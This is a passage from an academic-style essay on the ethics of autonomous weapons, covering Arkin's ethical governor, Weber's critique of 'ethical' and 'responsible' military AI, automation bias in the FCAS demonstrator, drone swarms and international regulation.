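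The same test applies to Arkin's design. If the number that stands for a robot's "guilt" were called a "damage counter", it would still be a useful safety feature, but few people would think it gave the robot a conscience. The ethical governor would be called a "rule checker", which is a fair description of what it does and would lead nobody to expect moral judgement from it.

Even the word "governor" may overstate what the software can do. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) discusses the metaphor as part of a wider criticism of turning morality into algorithms. Watt's governor worked because it responded directly to the steam engine's speed. A robot has no sensor that detects whether an attack is lawful, so its governor has to rely on labels from other software.

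The political theorist Elke Schwarz extends the criticism from names to the whole approach. Schwarz's chapter "Engineering Moral Failure?", in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), is about the challenges of algorithmic ethics for these weapons. In *Death Machines* (2018), Schwarz argued that once people treat ethics as a technical problem, they lose sight of the questions that no procedure can settle. With the convoy demonstration, for example, engineers can debate how much damage to allow for a target of a given importance without asking whether anyone should be bombing a convoy next to a hospital.

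Kinne and Stojanov, in *Grounding Drones' Ethical Use Reasoning*, ask what evidence there is that machines will eventually be morally superior. They also question whether it helps to frame the discussion around classical war between states, given the circumstances in which most of these weapons programmes began. The strikes Weber wrote about hit houses, whereas Arkin's scenarios have soldiers, convoys and marked kill zones.

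William Fleischman, who teaches computing, draws the harshest conclusion. He calls research on the governor immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" for developing autonomous weapons, and says engineers should refuse to take part. "Smoke-screen" suggests deliberate deception, but Weber's argument does not depend on deception, because a sincere researcher's work can reassure people just as well, and perhaps better.

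Arkin replies that the aim is to protect non-combatants, whom human soldiers already kill in numbers he considers unacceptable. His article in the German journal's 2014 issue is about lethal autonomous systems and their civilian victims. He has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet the required standard, but opposes a ban. His support for a moratorium is a good answer to Fleischman, since someone putting up a smoke-screen would be unlikely to ask for the weapons to be delayed. It is a weaker answer to Weber, because governments can quote Arkin's hopes for these weapons and ignore his conditions.

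Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, would drop the word "ethical". He considers debate about machines with something like human moral cognition to be science fiction, and asks only for machines that are reliable, safe and fully compliant with international law. Taking his advice would remove the wishful naming that Sharkey and Suchman object to, but the problem of legitimation would remain, because "lawful" also reassures people and the ESIL essay shows how much disagreement there is about what the law permits.

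### Whether a legitimating proposal can still save lives

Ethical software could do more good than harm even if Weber is right that calling a weapon ethical makes it easier to accept. Total civilian deaths are the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians each strike kills. Software that worked would reduce the average, while public acceptance might increase the number of strikes. If 100 strikes kill three civilians each, 300 civilians die. If the software reduced the average to one, the total would stay below 300 until the number of strikes tripled.

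On this reading, Weber and Arkin address different factors in the total harm. Arkin compares a robot with a soldier in the same attack, while Weber asks how many attacks there will be. Neither has the numbers to show which effect would be larger. If the governor failed to reduce the average harm per attack, only the increase in attacks that Weber fears would remain.

*The Legitimation of Violence* (1994), by the legal scholars Chris Jochnick and Roger Normand, makes a similar charge against the laws of war. They argued that states had deliberately written those laws to favour military necessity over humanitarian values, and that the laws had done more to facilitate violence in war than to restrain it, because they made it appear legal. But if a proposal should be rejected simply because it can help legitimate violence, the ban on attacking civilians should be rejected too. Few critics of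 drones would accept that, and Weber herself relies on the ban when she criticises drone strikes.

A better test is whether a rule ever stops the people who adopt it from doing something they want to do. A ban on poison gas restrains an army if it makes the army give up a useful weapon, even if the ban also makes the rest of the army's conduct look better. The governor would pass this test if it regularly blocked attacks that commanders wanted and they did not override it. Arkin's simulation could not show this, since no commander had anything to lose when the drone flew away from the funeral. Operators can switch off the constraints, which is some reason to doubt that the governor would pass.

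Whether ethics research has made autonomous weapons more acceptable is a factual question, and it would take different evidence to show an effect on funding, policy or public opinion. For funding, the best evidence would be budget documents in which officials cite work like Arkin's as a reason to pay for a weapon they might otherwise have dropped. The military is known to have paid for the ethics research in both Arkin's project and a report on military robots that the US Navy commissioned from Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008). This shows that the armed forces wanted such research, which fits Weber's argument but also fits the innocent explanation that they wanted to know how to avoid war crimes.

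A decision to approve an autonomous weapon because of its ethical software would be evidence that Weber's argument holds for policy. Such a decision is very unlikely to exist, because the ethical governor has run only in simulation. The closest parallel again comes from drones. Ramazani argues that the Obama administration used a logic of the "lesser evil", weighing some civilian deaths against a greater military good, to justify targeted killing and make it seem normal. The administration's speeches are good evidence that officials used moral language, but not that the strikes would have stopped without it.

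Public approval is the easiest of these to test. Researchers could describe the same weapon to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one that it has an ethical governor, and compare how many people in each group support using it. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that people in the United States became more willing to support autonomous weapons when they heard that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them. This supports Weber's assumption that approval depends on how a weapon is described, but Horowitz varied the military reasons for having the weapon and did not test the claim that it was ethical. Bernhard Seidl's chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* studies how public discourse in Japan both legitimises and contests these weapons. The contesting matters because an "ethical" label could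 also backfire by prompting people to ask what the weapon would do without the ethical software.

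## How Weber extended the argument to human control and responsible military AI

Governments have promised that people will keep control of armed machines and that military software will follow ethical principles, but they have rarely promised a robot with a conscience. Since 2015, Weber has tested the two more common promises, starting with decisions that people make long before a weapon fires.

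### How a civilian becomes a target

In 2015, Weber and the communication scholar Cheris Kramarae published "Categorizing Life and Death", a chapter in a book on the work of Susan Leigh Star. Weber had already applied Star's ideas about classification to drone strikes in 2010. Paderborn University lists the chapter's subtitle as "The Unmaking of Civilians in US Robot Wars". The word "unmaking" suggests that someone can stop being a civilian in official records without changing their behavior.

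US practice shows how this could happen. In 2012, the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Shoker (2018) examined this "military-age male" category in a doctoral thesis. Under such a rule, if a missile kills five men and nobody investigates, officials record no civilian deaths and the strike looks precise, even if the men were civilians.

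Categories also affected whom the United States attacked. Suchman, Weber and their co-editors recount in the introduction to *Tracking and Targeting*, a 2017 journal special issue, that the CIA began by killing named people and moved on to "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Analysts might not know the name of the person they had selected. For example, a district's only doctor might look like an important member of a network because he or she often phones suspected fighters.

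An operator who can veto the final shot might not catch such a mistake. If the task is to confirm that the man on the screen is the man in the file, the operator can do it perfectly and still approve killing the doctor.

### Why autonomy cannot sit inside a robot

Weber (2023) explains in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that people often confuse two meanings of "autonomy". In ethics and everyday life, an autonomous person acts consciously and by their own choice. In robotics, autonomy means purposeful behaviour, such as a torpedo steering towards a target. Today's weapons are far more sophisticated than a torpedo, but people still program their goals and categories. Complex software can behave in ways its makers didn't expect, but it does so without intention.

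In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Suchman and Weber make the more radical argument that autonomy arises from the way people and machines work together and is not something either has on its own. They trace machine autonomy back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and examine a US military roadmap for 2013 to 2038. The roadmap describes progress from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones that make decisions without it, but Suchman and Weber deny that this progress is inevitable.

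Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line* discusses their chapter alongside a missile test that illustrates the idea. A US bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile off southern California, and the bomber's crew directed it at first. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut communication with them, selected one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous, while the physicist Mark Gubrud called it artificial intelligence outside human control. Both descriptions cover only the missile, but engineers had written its instructions for selecting a ship, and other people had planned the flight and launched it. If any of them had decided differently, the missile could have hit a different ship.

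Enemark reaches a similar view with a less philosophical argument in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament. Adding AI to a weapon usually redistributes tasks between software and people rather than handing the whole system to the software.

The extended argument gives Weber a reason to reject the ethical governor beyond those she gave in 2009, because whether an attack is lawful depends on labels, maps, thresholds and orders that come from outside the governor. It also creates a problem for opponents of autonomous weapons, including Weber. Many of them want a person, not a machine, to decide whether to kill, but a person who sees the battlefield mainly through the machine's software does not make that decision independently of the machine.

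The danger of spreading agency across a whole system is that everyone can then blame someone else. Suchman and Weber therefore insist that law and politics must still single out human responsibility, even though human and machine actions are inseparable in practice. These claims are compatible, since courts can hold a company's director responsible for a disaster to which hundreds of employees contributed. But a court needs some rule for deciding who is responsible for what, and in 2024 Weber still described this as an open question.

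In early legal work on this problem, *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting mistakes will usually come from a series of linked errors by people and machines, and that lawyers should therefore look for accountability across the whole system instead of asking whether the human or the weapon made the mistake.

### An 83% match on an operator's screen

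Weber makes her most detailed case against human control in *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* (Hälterlein and Weber, 2024), which examines the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project due around 2040. FCAS would connect a new fighter jet, uncrewed aircraft and other weapons through a shared "combat cloud". Software in the cloud would help crews observe, orient themselves, decide and act faster than an enemy.

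Airbus and Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE research institute founded the project's ethics forum in 2019. Its members come from German ministries, universities, think tanks and churches. The forum considers a high degree of automation unavoidable because a slower system would be useless against a faster enemy. It also maintains that an "informed, aware, and accountable human operator" can keep the whole system under control.

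A simulation called the Ethical AI Demonstrator is meant to show how. In one scenario, drones search for enemy air defences. The operator sees two vehicles from above, and the software gives one an 83% probability of being a Russian Pantsir-S1 air-defence vehicle. It marks the vehicle's "cannon" and "radar" and displays green ticks beside "RoE" (rules of engagement) and "SIGINT" (signals intelligence). The operator can click to review or investigate the target. The tick for rules of engagement resembles the ethical governor's rule check, except that a person makes the final decision.

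Hälterlein and Weber argue that this person's control would be largely nominal, first because of speed. Operators must either investigate every object, and lose most of the time that automation saved, or trust the software. Checking 40 objects at 15 seconds each would take ten minutes. This conflict is real, but its severity depends on the mission. Software that finds 40 vehicles in hours of video still saves a lot of time after a ten-minute check, but ten minutes is too long when a missile is incoming.

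The software's explanations may not help much either. It can mark a radar and a cannon without showing the operator why it classified them that way, or why it attributed them to a Pantsir and not to another vehicle. Image recognition often relies on neural networks, whose workings even experts cannot follow in detail, so giving a pilot the code and training data would not be enough to explain the identification.

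This objection goes too far if it assumes that control requires understanding every calculation. Pilots use radar without being able to build one, and an operator could check the software's answer against another sensor or send a drone closer. The better version of the objection is that people trust instruments because they know when those instruments fail, but an enemy will deliberately create conditions that nobody tested, for example by disguising vehicles.

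The demonstration also shows an easy scene. On a busy street, the software might have to select which of many vehicles to highlight, using a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are air-defence vehicles. If the software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, the operator sees about 29 possible targets, of which about 20 are harmless. A higher threshold would remove some of the 20 but might also hide some of the nine. Whoever sets the threshold therefore influences which mistakes are likely before the operator judges any targets.

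People also tend to accept what software recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead an operator to attack a wrongly flagged vehicle or to overlook a real threat that the software missed. Hälterlein and Weber cite research linking this bias to incidents in the Iraq War in which the US Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft. They also cite a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that training and instructions to check cannot prevent the bias and that teams suffer from it too, so adding a second operator is not a complete safeguard. A precise-looking figure such as 83% may strengthen the bias by seeming objective.

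Hälterlein and Weber conclude that it would be wrong to hold operators fully responsible for fatal errors, that meaningful human control is impossible without giving up the speed of automation, and that real control seems unachievable even then. Their evidence supports the first conclusion best. The last is much stronger than the evidence, since automation bias makes people miss more errors but not all of them. That conclusion is also based mainly on one demonstration of a system that does not exist yet. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2024) reaches a narrower conclusion, that technical and conceptual barriers rule out such control in some applications.

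### What responsible AI principles leave out

France in 2019, the US Department of Defense in 2020 and NATO in 2021 all published strategies or principles for responsible military AI. Hälterlein and Weber call this turn to responsibility an evasive manoeuvre by major powers, armed forces and arms companies facing criticism of autonomous weapons. This applies the legitimation argument about "ethical" machines to "responsible" AI.

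On practical grounds, Hälterlein and Weber object that principles cannot remove the conflicts in the design of military AI. Under the US principle of traceability, for example, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but the principle cannot make a neural network understandable to a pilot with seconds to decide. An army could still follow it by using such software only where operators have time to check it, so principles can still have some effect. But the commitments Hälterlein and Weber criticise are voluntary, so nothing outside the army forces it to do this.

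Hälterlein and Weber also wrote about the subject for computing professionals in a four-page German article, "Ethische KI im Krieg?" ("Ethical AI in war?"), published in 2024. Its subtitle refers to the limits of "Responsible AI in the Military Domain", the name of a series of international summits that began in The Hague in 2023.

Hälterlein and Weber find faults in both the demonstration and the principles, but they do not propose a better interface or another standard of control. Weber offers an alternative in other recent work, where she calls for a ban on autonomous weapons and for new arms treaties.

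### Drone swarms and the cost of a fighter jet

Weber argues for the ban in her article on swarms. She thinks armed forces and industry play down the danger by describing autonomous weapons as precise, clean and, more recently, "responsible". Hollywood films about an evil superintelligence also make the real weapons easy to dismiss, because they exaggerate what AI can do. Weber quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell and colleagues, who had heard senior defence officials reject the risk because their experts did not expect "the Skynet thing", a reference to the computer system in the *Terminator* films.

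Weber prefers *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of technology. In the film, swarms of small drones use face recognition and social media profiles to find and kill politicians and student activists. The drones have no consciousness or goals of their own. They are dangerous because a few people could launch thousands of them, which is why Weber calls such swarms potential weapons of mass destruction.

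The film illustrates that possibility well but does not show how likely it is, since its drones always work and nobody defends against them. It also aims to persuade, like the military advertising Weber criticises. Her evidence for actual use is weaker than her argument about scale. She acknowledges that nobody confirmed a UN report of autonomous drones in Libya in 2020. Her other example is an announcement by Saker, a Ukrainian drone company with an interest in making its product sound advanced.

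Weber's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* returns to FCAS to ask how the aircraft would affect the climate, rather than how it would select targets. She notes that FCAS publicity promotes a working group on responsibility but doesn't mention emissions. In an hour of flight, an American F-35 fighter burns about 5,600 litres of fuel, 60% more than the older F-16, and emits roughly 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to a study Weber cites, replacing fossil fuel with synthetic fuel would remove only about a third of a flight's warming effect, because burning any fuel at high altitude also causes warming.

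Building the aircraft also takes scarce materials. One F-35 needs 417 kilograms of rare earths, metals that wind turbines and electric cars also use. China processes at least 85% of the world's rare earth ore. Weber expects arms companies to outbid civilian buyers, which would slow the move to clean energy. She doubts that FCAS and similar systems will ever be finished.

Weber's complaint that a "responsible" label hides important harms continues her 2009 critique. Her argument about climate and raw materials is new and has little to do with autonomy, because it would apply equally to a fighter jet without AI. Her forecast is also hard to test. She mentions rumours that Germany might leave FCAS for a rival project. If FCAS collapsed over such a dispute, that would not show that fuel or metals had stopped it.

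### The case for keeping people in control

Defenders of human control want humans to be able to stop a failing attack, to answer for it, and to make the moral decision to kill. Hälterlein and Weber's evidence mostly concerns the ability to stop an attack. On who should answer for it, they argue that operators should not carry full responsibility, which still allows commanders, officials and manufacturers to carry some. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with a line from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear navy. Rickover held that people who delegate responsibility still keep it, and that sharing it does not reduce anyone's portion.

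*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen et al., 2023) offers a good answer to the problem of speed. It treats control as something that several people exercise over a long period, both before and during a mission. Planners might restrict the drones to one valley, allow attacks on vehicles but never on people, and set a high threshold, so that the operator's final click is only one of several safeguards.

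This answer accepts much of what Suchman and Weber say about people and machines working as a whole. One weakness is that planning covers only what planners foresee. If a family shelters beside an air-defence vehicle after the plan is complete, someone still has to notice them in time.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the same journal issue as Hälterlein and Weber's, argues against drawing blanket conclusions from the unreliability of such weapons, because reliability depends on who uses a weapon and where. This is similar to Sparrow's distinction between submarines and infantry in towns. It fits the evidence better than the claim that control is impossible everywhere, but it leaves armies to judge which places are suitable.

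Interviews with insiders also suggest that human control will remain a practical question for some time. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews a book by Anthony King, who spoke to 123 people in or around the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors. King concludes that AI is neither replacing people nor becoming their equal partner. This supports Weber's attention to how people use the software, but people in the sector have reasons to stress that humans remain in charge.

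### What official rules rely on

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. In 2019, its members endorsed guiding principles under which people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they did not agree on how much control this requires. Because they decide by consensus, a single state can block a ban.

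Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, had told a meeting of the forum's experts that lawful autonomy depends on situational awareness, whether a person, a machine or a combination of the two is acting. This test requires a person in front of a screen to understand what is happening around the target, so their presence alone is not enough.

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and its use. The directive also applies the department's 2020 AI principles, one of which is that systems should be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system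 off. This has little to do with Arkin's governor, despite the similar name.

The International Committee of the Red Cross also called for prohibitions in 2021. It recommended binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that took note of proposals to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Neither text allows ethical software to replace human judgement.

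Supporters of regulation still have to explain why autonomous weapons need human control when other harmful weapons do not. Bareis and Bächle raise this question in their introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, pointing out that few people demand human oversight of anti-personnel landmines. A landmine also attacks without anyone deciding at that moment, and it cannot tell a soldier from a child. The members of the 1997 Ottawa treaty chose to ban the mines altogether.
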